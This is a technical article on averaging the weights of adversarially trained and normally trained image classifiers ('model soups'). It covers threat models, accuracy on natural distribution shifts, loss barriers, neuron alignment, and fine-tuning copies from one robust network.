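# Weight interpolation and model soups between adversarially and normally trained image classifiers

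## Adversarial training, natural shifts and averaged weights

Weight interpolation between adversarially and normally trained image classifiers makes new classifiers out of two existing ones. An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Ordinary training produces networks that label ordinary photographs well, but an attacker can make them mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training trains the network on such altered pictures, which removes much of this weakness but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

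Two trained networks of the same design can be combined into a third by averaging their weights, the numbers that define each network, in any proportion. If the two share enough of their training, the third behaves like something in between, and changing the proportion trades accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, called these mixtures adversarial model soups and were, to their knowledge, the first to study them. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended the idea to networks that resist different kinds of attack. Both groups worked mostly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whose usual test set has 50,000 images.

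### Training against an attacker

The output of a network with weights θ on an image x is f(θ, x). The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label y. Nominal training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on unmodified images small, which produces a nominal model. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly.

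Resistance to attack means nothing until someone says what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model. Croce and colleagues write it as a set of allowed perturbations δ around each image:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the second condition keeps the altered picture a valid picture. The radius ε limits the size of the change, and p sets the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which leaves room for large changes to a few pixels. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ℓ∞, 4 for ℓ2 and 255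 for ℓ1. Since image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by as many as four steps.

Adversarial training then puts the attacker inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that most later work uses:

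$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f(\theta, x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If Δ(x) contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to nominal training.

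Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training usually approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats. The training step that follows uses the perturbed image with its original label.

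Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. A better attack could lower this figure but not raise it. Images that the network mislabels without any attack also count as wrong, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained the two networks that serve as the baseline for much of this literature. Both are copies of ViT-B16, a Vision Transformer with 86 million weights that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained one copy, the nominal model, only on clean images, and the other on images perturbed by two steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. On ImageNet, the nominal model reached 82.64% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one 76.88%. Under a 40-step PGD attack at the same radius, the nominal model scored 0% and the adversarially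 trained one 56.19%. Under a stronger mixture of attacks, the adversarially trained model scored 54.15%, the best result on ImageNet at the time by 6.55 points.

So clean accuracy fell by 5.76 points, while robust accuracy rose by about 56 points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Most users of image classifiers have no attacker to worry about, but their images do differ from the training set for other reasons.

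### What happens on natural shifts

A natural shift is a change in the images that no attacker chose, such as blur, a different photographer, or drawings instead of photos. Researchers measure its effect with test sets called ImageNet variants, which use all or some of ImageNet's classes. One variant, ReaL, keeps the original images and changes only the labels. The table gives the scores on these variants for the same two ViT-B16 networks from Rebuffi and colleagues.

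| Test set | What it holds | Nominal | Adversarial | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 82.64% | 76.88% | −5.76 |
| ReaL | The same photographs with corrected labels, several per image where needed | 87.33% | 83.91% | −3.42 |
| V2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by the original procedure | 71.42% | 64.81% | −6.61 |
| A | 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network gets wrong | 28.03% | 12.35% | −15.68 |
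| C | The original photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage | 64.45% | 55.44% | −9.01 |
| R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | 47.94% | 55.76% | +7.82 |
| Sketch | Some 50,000 hand-drawn sketches of all 1,000 classes | 34.43% | 40.11% | +5.68 |
| Conflict Stimuli | 1,280 images with the shape of one class and the texture of another | 30.47% | 59.45% | +28.98 |
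| Mean of the eight | | 55.84% | 56.09% | +0.25 |

The means are almost equal, but the gap is 16 points one way on one shift and 29 points the other way on another. Whether adversarial training helps therefore depends on the natural shift.

The network loses 5.76 points of accuracy on the original ImageNet images and 6.61 on V2. A somewhat larger loss on V2 is expected. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who built V2, found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that each point of accuracy gained on the original images goes with a gain of more than one point on V2.

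On ImageNet-A, however, resistance to small perturbations evidently does not help, and the adversarially trained network scores less than half of what the nominal one does. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the dataset in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading large numbers of pictures for each class and deleting every one that a ResNet-50, a widely used older network, could label. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. The photographs are real and unaltered, and "adversarial" in the title refers to how they were selected.

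The loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C is surprising, because noise and blur seem to resemble an attacker's perturbation. The set applies each corruption at five levels of severity. Croce and colleagues count 15 corruptions, while *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a longer version with 19. Even the mildest level can change pixel values by far more than 4/255, which may partly explain the loss. Croce and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training improved accuracy on such corruptions, but only after careful tuning of the norm and radius.

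The three gains all came on images that keep an object's outline but discard or falsify its photographic surface: paintings, sketches and shape–texture conflicts. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured how often networks follow shape when shape and texture disagree. A normally trained ResNet-50 did so in 21% of the cases where it named either the shape or the texture correctly, and the same architecture after adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 4/255 did so in 62%. People do so in about 96%. Shape bias does not explain the whole pattern, however. Across 48 versions of ResNet-50, it failed to predict performance on the full range of benchmarks, and among the adversarially trained networks, scores on renditions and sketches peaked at a rough balance between shape and texture.

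The scores also depend heavily on the architecture and the radius. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 gains on ImageNet-R, from 36.16% to 38.92%, but drops on ImageNet-Sketch, from 24.09% to 21.87%, although the ViT-B16 gained there. It also loses more than the ViT-B16 on ordinary ImageNet, falling from 76.15% to 63.87%. At 1/255, its accuracy improves on both shifts, to 40.96% on ImageNet-R and 24.51% on ImageNet-Sketch, and at 8/255 it is below the nominal model's on both. ImageNet-A is useless for this comparison because its images were chosen to be ones a ResNet-50 gets wrong, and the nominal ResNet-50 scores 0.03%.

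### Why theory predicts no single sign either

Part of the theoretical work concerns spurious features, meaning cues that go along with the label in the training data without determining it. The background of a photograph is the usual example: most pictures of water birds contain water. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. They showed that adversarial training there amounts to minimising

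$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where σ_θ is the typical size of the prediction error, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and q is the dual of the attacker's norm (1/p + 1/q = 1). The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the norm decides which weights are cheap. Suppose the model splits one weight into two halves, placing one half on a core feature and the other on a spurious one. Against an ℓ2 attacker the penalty shrinks by a factor of √2, and against an ℓ1 attacker it halves. Against an ℓ∞ attacker it stays the same. Training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks thus rewards the model for leaning on spurious features. Training against ℓ∞ attacks does so only if those features vary on a larger scale than the core ones, because then a small weight on them goes a long way.

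A model that relies on backgrounds does worse when the backgrounds change. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than normally trained networks did. The effect was stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ training. This is good evidence about backgrounds, but it does not contradict the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where mainly the object's surface changes.

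Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect on spurious features reverses. They studied a linear classifier on synthetic Gaussian data with one core and one spurious feature. The effect depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how easily each feature separates the two classes. When agreement is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations make the classifier rely less on the spurious feature, and its accuracy on balanced test data rises. When agreement is nearly complete, this improvement occurs only if the core feature is the easier one to learn. To keep the analysis tractable, they perturbed the data once using a first classifier and trained a second on the result, but experiments with ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern. Because all the data is synthetic,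 the results show that the effect can go either way, but not which way it goes for a given set of photographs.

### Averaging the weights

If one network is better on photographs and the other on drawings and under attack, the obvious wish is for a network with some of both. Weight interpolation tries to get it by arithmetic:

$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{nominal}} + w\,\theta_{\text{adversarial}}$$

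Each weight of the new network is the average of the two weights in the same position. With w = 0 the nominal model comes back, and with w = 1 the adversarially trained one. The general form, for n networks of the same architecture, is a model soup:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Some of the proportions w_i can be negative, which is called extrapolation. For example, proportions of 1.2 for one network and −0.2 for another still sum to one, and the resulting network lies beyond the first, on the side away from the second.

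A soup averages the weights of several networks, needs no extra training and runs as fast as a single network. An ensemble averages the networks' outputs, so it has to run all of them on every image. The two methods give the same result when the networks differ only in a final linear layer. Otherwise they differ, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks' weights can fail completely.

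The idea that averaging weights might succeed came from work that didn't involve adversarial attacks. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", with no training on the task, by checking which of several candidary captions fits best. Fine-tuning their largest CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average over five natural shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. An equal average scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifts, better than either model on both.

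The name "soup" comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Researchers who fine-tune a large model usually try many settings and keep only the best result. *Model soups* instead averages the weights of several of the fine-tuned models. Its greedy recipe ranks the models by accuracy on held-out images, then goes down the list and keeps each one in the average only if the average does not get worse. From 72 fine-tuned versions of a smaller CLIP model, this produced a soup with 81.03% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.75% on the natural shifts, compared with 80.38% and 47.83% for the best single version.

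In both cases, every ingredient network could already classify the images in question well. A nominally trained network and an adversarially trained one differ more. They were trained to minimise different losses, as Croce and colleagues stress, and the nominal network classifies no attacked images correctly. Improving on both networks at once would be a demanding standard here, so a more modest one is needed.

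### The frontier and the chord

Each model is a point on a plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A model is on the frontier of a set if no other model in the set is at least as accurate on both measures and more accurate on one. When only the nominal and adversarially trained ViT-B16 are compared, both are on the frontier, since each is more accurate on one measure. A family of soups traces a curve between them, but a smooth curve is not an achievement in itself, because a much cruder method can also fill the gap.

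Keep both networks. For each incoming image, toss a coin that selects the adversarially trained network with probability w and the nominal one otherwise. Let c_N and c_A be the two clean accuracies and r_N and r_A the two robust accuracies. The expected clean accuracy of this procedure is

$$(1-w)\,c_N + w\,c_A$$

which is a point on the straight line between the parents' clean scores, at a distance set by w.

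For robust accuracy, suppose the attacker knows both networks and the odds, but must fix the perturbation before the coin falls. Take one image, and let n(δ) equal 1 if the nominal network labels it correctly under perturbation δ and 0 if not. Define a(δ) in the same way for the adversarially trained network. The attacker wants to make the chance of a correct label as small as possible, and

$$\min_{\delta}\,\big[(1-w)\,n(\delta) + w\,a(\delta)\big] \;\ge\; (1-w)\min_{\delta} n(\delta) + w\min_{\delta} a(\delta)$$

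The inequality holds because the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each network on the right-hand side but must use the same one for both on the left. Averaged over all images, the right-hand side is (1−w)·r_N + w·r_A, so the robust accuracy of the coin toss lies on or above the straight line between the parents. It lies above the line if, for at least one image, each network can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both. If the attacker sees the coin toss before choosing a perturbation, they can attack the selected network, and the robust accuracy lies exactly on the line.

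For the ViT-B16 pair, choosing between the two networks by a fair coin flip for each image gives a clean accuracy of (82.64 + 76.88)/2 = 79.76% and a robust accuracy of at least (0 + 56.19)/2 = 28.1%. Using the harsher attack's figure of 54.15% lowers that bound to 27.1%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%, because the attacker can always fool the nominal network, which handles half of the images. The true value is probably near the lower bound, because the nominal network is so easy to fool that the attacker can use most of the perturbation on the other one. Along the chord, the straight line between the two networks' accuracies, robust accuracy rises by about 9.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost.

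The same reasoning applies to natural shifts. With no attacker to react, the expected accuracy of a coin toss between two models lies exactly on the chord between their accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues used this baseline for WiSE-FT. A coin toss between their two CLIP models would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts, and the network with averaged weights scored more than five points higher on each.

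By the same standard, a soup of a nominal and an adversarially trained network is interesting only if it keeps clearly more than 28.1% accuracy under attack at 79.76% clean accuracy. A soup that only reaches the chord would still have practical advantages over the coin toss, because it needs the memory of one network instead of two and always gives the same answer to the same picture. With the coin toss, an attacker who can submit the same altered picture repeatedly can keep trying until the nominal network is selected.

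## Why the two models must share part of their training

Averaging the weights of a nominal and an adversarially trained network usually produces a network that performs poorly if the two were trained separately from scratch. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two independently trained ViT-B16 networks described above. The table compares the averaged networks with the chord, which is the scores from picking one of the two networks at random for each image.

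| Share of the nominal network | Clean accuracy, averaged | Clean accuracy, chord | Robust accuracy, averaged | Robust accuracy, chord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.88% | 76.88% | 56.19% | 56.19% |
| 10% | 28.72% | 77.46% | 8.56% | 50.57% |
| 20% | 1.38% | 78.03% | 0.06% | 44.95% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 79.76% | 0.01% | 28.10% |
| 80% | 43.25% | 81.49% | 0.14% | 11.24% |
| 90% | 78.56% | 82.06% | 0.01% | 5.62% |
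| 100% | 82.64% | 82.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Mixing 10% of the nominal network into the adversarially trained one lowers clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72%, even though the nominal network is the better of the two on clean images. Robust accuracy falls from 56.19% to 8.56%. An equal average of the two networks labels 0.14% of clean images correctly, which is about the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Mixing 10% of the adversarially trained network into the nominal one lowers clean accuracy by only 4 points but adds no robustness.

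The two networks were trained separately and minimised different losses. Either difference could explain the failure, but other experiments point to the separate training. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, averaged small Vision Transformers trained with the same objective and differing only in their random seeds, and the averages still performed badly. Croce and colleagues averaged networks that had different objectives but started from the same trained network, and those averages worked.

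### The same function in a different order

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take two tiny networks with one input and two hidden neurons each:

$$f_A(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x) + (-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-1\cdot x)$$

$$f_B(x) = (-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-1\cdot x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x)$$

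Suppose networks A and B both compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, but have their two hidden neurons in opposite order. Weight averaging combines the weights at each position. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so the average is 0, and the other three weights also average to 0. The averaged network therefore returns 0 for every input. If network B instead has a share w in the average, the output is (1−2w)²x, so even a 10% share reduces the output by 36%.

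The same freedom exists in every hidden layer of a large network. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and offsets going into a layer, W₂ the weights coming out, φ the nonlinear function and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

$$W_2\,\varphi(W_1x+b_1) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\varphi(PW_1x+Pb_1)$$

because φ treats each neuron separately and the reordering on the way in cancels the one on the way out. A layer with 512 neurons, the size that Theus and colleagues used, has 512! orderings, more than 10¹¹⁶⁶, and all of them compute the same function. Nothing in training prefers one over another. The random initial weights and the random order of the training images settle which neuron ends up doing what, so two separate runs almost never agree. Copies of a single trained network start out with the same order, and brief further training gives them little reason to change it.

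Reordering neurons is not the only way to change a network's weights without changing its function. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number a and divide its outgoing weights by a. For example, if one network has the weights 1 and 1 in sequence and another has 10 and 0.1, both multiply a positive input by 1, but their average multiplies it by 5.5 × 0.55, or about 3. The error grows without limit as a increases. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses such symmetries to prove that the rise in loss between two equally good networks can be arbitrarily large. Under further assumptions, this holds even when the neurons of the first two layers may be reordered. The proof shows that such pairs of networks exist, but not that training typically produces them.

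### Loss barriers on straight and curved paths

The usual measure of such a failure is the loss barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines it for networks θ_a and θ_b as

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b)=\max_{w\in[0,1]}\Big(L\big((1-w)\theta_a+w\theta_b\big)-\big[(1-w)L(\theta_a)+wL(\theta_b)\big]\Big)$$

which is the greatest height of the loss above the chord between the two networks' own losses. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has found. Some authors, among them Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, subtract the plain mean of the two losses instead. That is fine for two networks of about equal loss, but not for a nominal and an adversarially trained network on attacked images. There the nominal network's own loss lies far above the mean, so even a perfectly straight slope between the two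 would count as a barrier. The chord is the right baseline for this pair. The pair also has two barriers, one for the loss on clean images and one for the loss under attack.

Two networks with a high barrier on the straight line may still have a low-loss curve between them. The studies that looked at adversarial training used quadratic Bézier curves:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_a + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_c + t^2\,\theta_b$$

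The endpoints stay fixed, and θ_c is a third full set of weights that determines how the path bends. Each training step picks a random t and adjusts θ_c to lower the loss of the network at that point on the path. A learned curve requires its own training run, unlike a soup.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, learned such curves between independently trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They tested pairs of normally trained networks, pairs of adversarially trained networks, and mixed pairs. When they trained the curve on clean images, the clean loss had no barrier for any pair. They then attacked nine networks along each curve with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the loss under attack had a barrier for every pair. This loss closely tracked how sharply the loss around each image curves as the pixel values change.

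Zhao and colleagues judged a barrier to be gone when the loss along the path was nearly flat. By that measure, training the curve on attacked images removed the barrier between two networks of the same kind, but not between a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. No path between the latter two can be flat under attack, because the losses at its ends are very different. The result therefore leaves open how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two end losses.

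In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked how much of such barriers comes from the order of the neurons. They ran both networks on the same training images, recorded how strongly each neuron responded, and paired the neurons in each layer to maximize the total correlation between their responses. Using 2,500 images gave the same pairing as using 10,000. They then reordered the second network to match the first before learning a curve between the two. They also proved that alignment tightens an upper bound on the average loss along the path, which makes an improvement plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

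Most of the experiments joined two normally trained networks. For one narrow network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, alignment raised accuracy at the worst point on the curve from 53.2% to 57.7%, compared with an average of 58.1% at the ends. Other experiments joined pairs of adversarially trained networks, using curves trained on attacked images. Without alignment, both clean and robust accuracy dropped between the ends of the curve. Alignment removed most or all of the drop in clean accuracy and much of the drop in robust accuracy. With a ResNet32, the midpoint of the aligned curve beat the ends by 5.3 points on clean images and 1.3 points under attack.

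| Study | Ends of the curve | Curve trained on | Neurons aligned | Barrier under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nominal, nominal | Clean images | No | Yes |
| | Nominal, nominal | Attacked images | No | No |
| | Nominal, adversarial | Clean images | No | Yes |
| | Nominal, adversarial | Attacked images | No | Yes |
| | Adversarial, adversarial | Clean images | No | Yes |
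| | Adversarial, adversarial | Attacked images | No | No |
| Tatro and colleagues | Adversarial, adversarial | Attacked images | No | Yes |
| | Adversarial, adversarial | Attacked images | Yes | Much smaller |

The two groups disagree about unaligned pairs of adversarially trained networks joined by a curve trained under attack, perhaps because they used different architectures. More importantly, neither group aligned a nominal network with an adversarially trained one. Tatro and colleagues concluded that the barrier between robust networks is mostly an artefact of neuron order. That may well be true, but it doesn't carry over to the mixed pair, because the two networks may also differ in what their neurons compute, and reordering can't match a neuron that has no counterpart. There is some evidence of such a difference in the ViT-B16 networks of Rebuffi and colleagues, where the first-layer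 filters respond mainly to light and dark after adversarial training and more to colour after nominal training.

### What newer work on alignment adds

For the Vision Transformers in the failed experiment, reordering neurons probably wouldn't be enough even if their training objectives had matched. Theus and colleagues measured barriers between small, normally trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69. By comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. Reordering alone lowered the barrier to 0.45 at best. It reached 0.00 only when they also allowed rotations of the residual stream, the vector of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The method learns the rotation and the reorderings by minimizing the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two parents, without changing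 what either parent computes.

This makes it conceivable that someone could align the ViT-B16 pair after all, but the experiment would be much harder. Theus and colleagues used six-layer networks that classified small images, and a single loss measured whether the alignment had succeeded. A normally trained and an adversarially trained network would need an alignment that works for both clean and attacked images.

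*Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that averages of independently trained networks also improve steadily as the networks get wider, until they match the originals without any reordering. But according to Kiss and colleagues, Git Re-Basin, a well-known method for reordering neurons, first reached zero barriers only with networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard ones. When Kiss and colleagues tested ResNet-20 themselves, large barriers remained at one and two times the standard width even after reordering. At 16 times the width, mixing 10% of an aligned partner into a network raised its accuracy by 0.18 points on average, while 10% of an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07. A similar step in a random direction had no effect, so the small gain depends on the partner being a trained network.

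Even well-aligned networks can have a barrier between them. *Model Merging* (2026) attributes part of this barrier to mismatched activation statistics, meaning that the averaged network's neurons differ from the parents' in the typical strength or spread of their responses. The shrinking signal in the two-neuron example is an extreme case. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained 1,600 simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, merged them in aligned pairs, and kept merging the results in pairs. They could not reproduce the zero barriers reported in Git Re-Basin, and accuracy fell with each round.

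The merged networks withstood stronger attacks better than the originals, although none of them had been trained on attacked images. Merging is no replacement for adversarial training, however. An ordinary penalty on large weights gave more robustness at most attack strengths. The attacks were also limited to FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and DeepFool, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues used long PGD runs.

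*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) summarizes the two known ways to get a low-loss straight line between two networks' weights: aligning the networks, or having them share an early part of their training. For mixtures of nominal and adversarially trained networks, only shared training is known to work. The amount needed varies, and in later work on image corruptions, a shared random initialization alone was not enough.

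### Fine-tuning copies of one robust network

Croce and colleagues train only one network from scratch, so all their models share that training. They first train this network, θ_∞, to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They then fine-tune separate copies of it to resist ℓ2 attacks (θ_{∞→2}), to resist ℓ1 attacks (θ_{∞→1}), or to classify clean images accurately (θ_{∞→nominal}). To mix nominal and adversarial training, they average the weights of θ_∞ and θ_{∞→nominal}.

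On ImageNet, the first stage takes 300 epochs (passes through the training images), while the fine-tuning takes a third of an epoch, one epoch or three. Croce and colleagues also cut the base learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to a tenth for fine-tuning. They did this because it gave better scores on the new goal, but smaller steps also keep the copies close together. On CIFAR-10 the stages take 200 and 10 epochs. The copies don't have to stay quite so close, since in their work on natural shifts the same group fine-tuned the nominal copy for 100 epochs and could still mix it with the others. Rebuffi and colleagues shared even more, using one network for both clean and attacked images and keeping only a single small input vector separate.

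Croce and colleagues start from the robust network because a short fine-tuning works much better in that direction. Training a nominal network first and fine-tuning a copy of it adversarially would also give the two models a common origin. They build on Croce and Hein (2021), who showed in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* how fast a robust network can gain a new kind of robustness. One of their networks, a small transformer called XCiT-S, resisted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet but scored only 2.7% under ℓ1 attacks. A single epoch of training on both kinds of attack raised that to 28.4%, but accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 72.8% to 68.0% on clean images. When they fine-tuned a normally trained network instead, its robustness was not competitive and its clean accuracy was low.

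The likely reason is that one copy has less to learn than the other. A nominal copy of the adversarially trained ViT-B16 has only about six points of clean accuracy to gain, whereas an adversarial copy of a nominal network must learn all its robustness during fine-tuning.

Starting from a normally trained network is possible but harder. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) fine-tunes such a network adversarially, with a learning rate that starts low and later decays quickly. This improved robustness and test accuracy by 7–8% when the starting networks had been trained on very large image collections. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) treats the same kind of start as a source of poor results on new tasks, and varies the attack radius during fine-tuning to counter it. The choice to start from the robust network instead therefore concerns the quality of the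 two models being averaged. Whether they can be averaged well depends on their having a common ancestor and not having moved too far from it.

### Why averaging helps inside one basin

Rebuffi and colleagues write that they have only an intuition, and no theory, for why shared parameters make soups possible. A second-order calculation supplies part of an explanation. Let θ₀ and θ₁ be the two networks, d = θ₁ − θ₀ the difference between their weights, and θ_w = θ₀ + wd the mixture. Suppose that the loss is quadratic in the region containing both, with gradient g at θ₀ and a constant Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Along the line,

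$$L(\theta_w) = L(\theta_0) + w\,g^{\top}d + \tfrac12 w^2\,d^{\top}Hd$$

Setting w = 1 gives L(θ₁), and with it the chord:

$$(1-w)L(\theta_0)+wL(\theta_1) = L(\theta_0) + w\,g^{\top}d + \tfrac12 w\,d^{\top}Hd$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$L(\theta_w) = (1-w)L(\theta_0) + wL(\theta_1) - \tfrac12\,w(1-w)\,d^{\top}Hd$$

dᵀHd measures how strongly the loss curves along the line between the networks. Inside a basin the loss curves upwards, so dᵀHd is positive and every mixture has a lower loss than the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. This reduction is greatest for the equal average, where it is dᵀHd/8. It also grows with the square of the distance between the networks, so mixing two nearly identical networks gains almost nothing.

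The formula also gives the location of the best mixture. If the parents' losses differ by less than dᵀHd/2, the lowest point on the line is between them and has a lower loss than either. If they differ by more, the lowest point is beyond the better parent, and only extrapolation can reach it. On attacked images, a nominal network has a much higher loss than an adversarially trained one, so a mixture of the two is unlikely to beat the adversarially trained network there, though its loss may still fall below the chord between theirs.

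The loss under attack is a maximum over perturbations, so it has kinks where the attacker switches from one perturbation to another, and the Hessian doesn't exist at those points. But the loss stays on or below the chord as long as it is convex along the line between the two models. If the loss is convex along that line for each fixed perturbation, the loss under attack is convex too, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. So in a common basin, a mixture can be at or below the chord on both clean and attacked images.

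All this breaks down when the curvature changes along the way. For any loss with continuous second derivatives, the exact relation is

$$L(\theta_w) = (1-w)L(\theta_0)+wL(\theta_1) - \int_0^1 G(w,s)\; d^{\top}H(\theta_s)\,d\;\mathrm{d}s$$

with G(w,s) = min(w,s)·(1 − max(w,s)), which is never negative. The gap to the chord is a weighted sum of the curvature at all points between the two networks. A barrier can therefore arise only if the loss curves downwards somewhere on the line, as it does over the top of a hill.

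Neither the curvature at the ends nor anything else measured in either network alone reveals the ridge between them. For the two-neuron networks above, if the loss is the average squared difference between output and x, and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss along the line is 16w²(1−w)². It is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, where the network always returns 0. Each end is the bottom of a separate basin with curvature +32. From that curvature, the quadratic formula predicts a loss of −4 in the middle, which is impossible for a squared error.

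Even where the approximation holds, it applies only to loss, which doesn't determine accuracy. A network can assign less probability to the correct label on many images without changing any of its answers, and tiny shifts in probability can change many of them. Only tests on images can therefore show whether the mixtures of Croce and colleagues beat the chord in accuracy.

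## Interpolating whole classifiers trained for different kinds of robustness

Croce and colleagues ran such tests with WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They used the ViT-B16 on ImageNet, and also a ResNet-50 for mixtures of three networks. Each mixture combined versions fine-tuned, as described above, from a single robust network.

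| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius | Fine-tuning of each copy | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 128/255 | 12 | 10 epochs | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | 255 | 1/3, 1 or 3 epochs | 5,000 |

The next table shows how such fine-tuning changes accuracy under each attack. The figures come from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* and cover two networks that had similar fine-tuning but were not used in the soups. The CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-70-16, fine-tuned for three epochs. The ImageNet network is the XCiT-S transformer, fine-tuned for one epoch and tested at an ℓ2 radius of 2 instead of 4.

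| Dataset | Copy | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Original, trained against ℓ∞ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| | Fine-tuned against ℓ2 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| | Fine-tuned against ℓ1 | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet | Original, trained against ℓ∞ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| | Fine-tuned against ℓ2 | 71.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% | 9.5% |
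| | Fine-tuned against ℓ1 | 65.8% | 25.2% | 47.1% | 33.9% |

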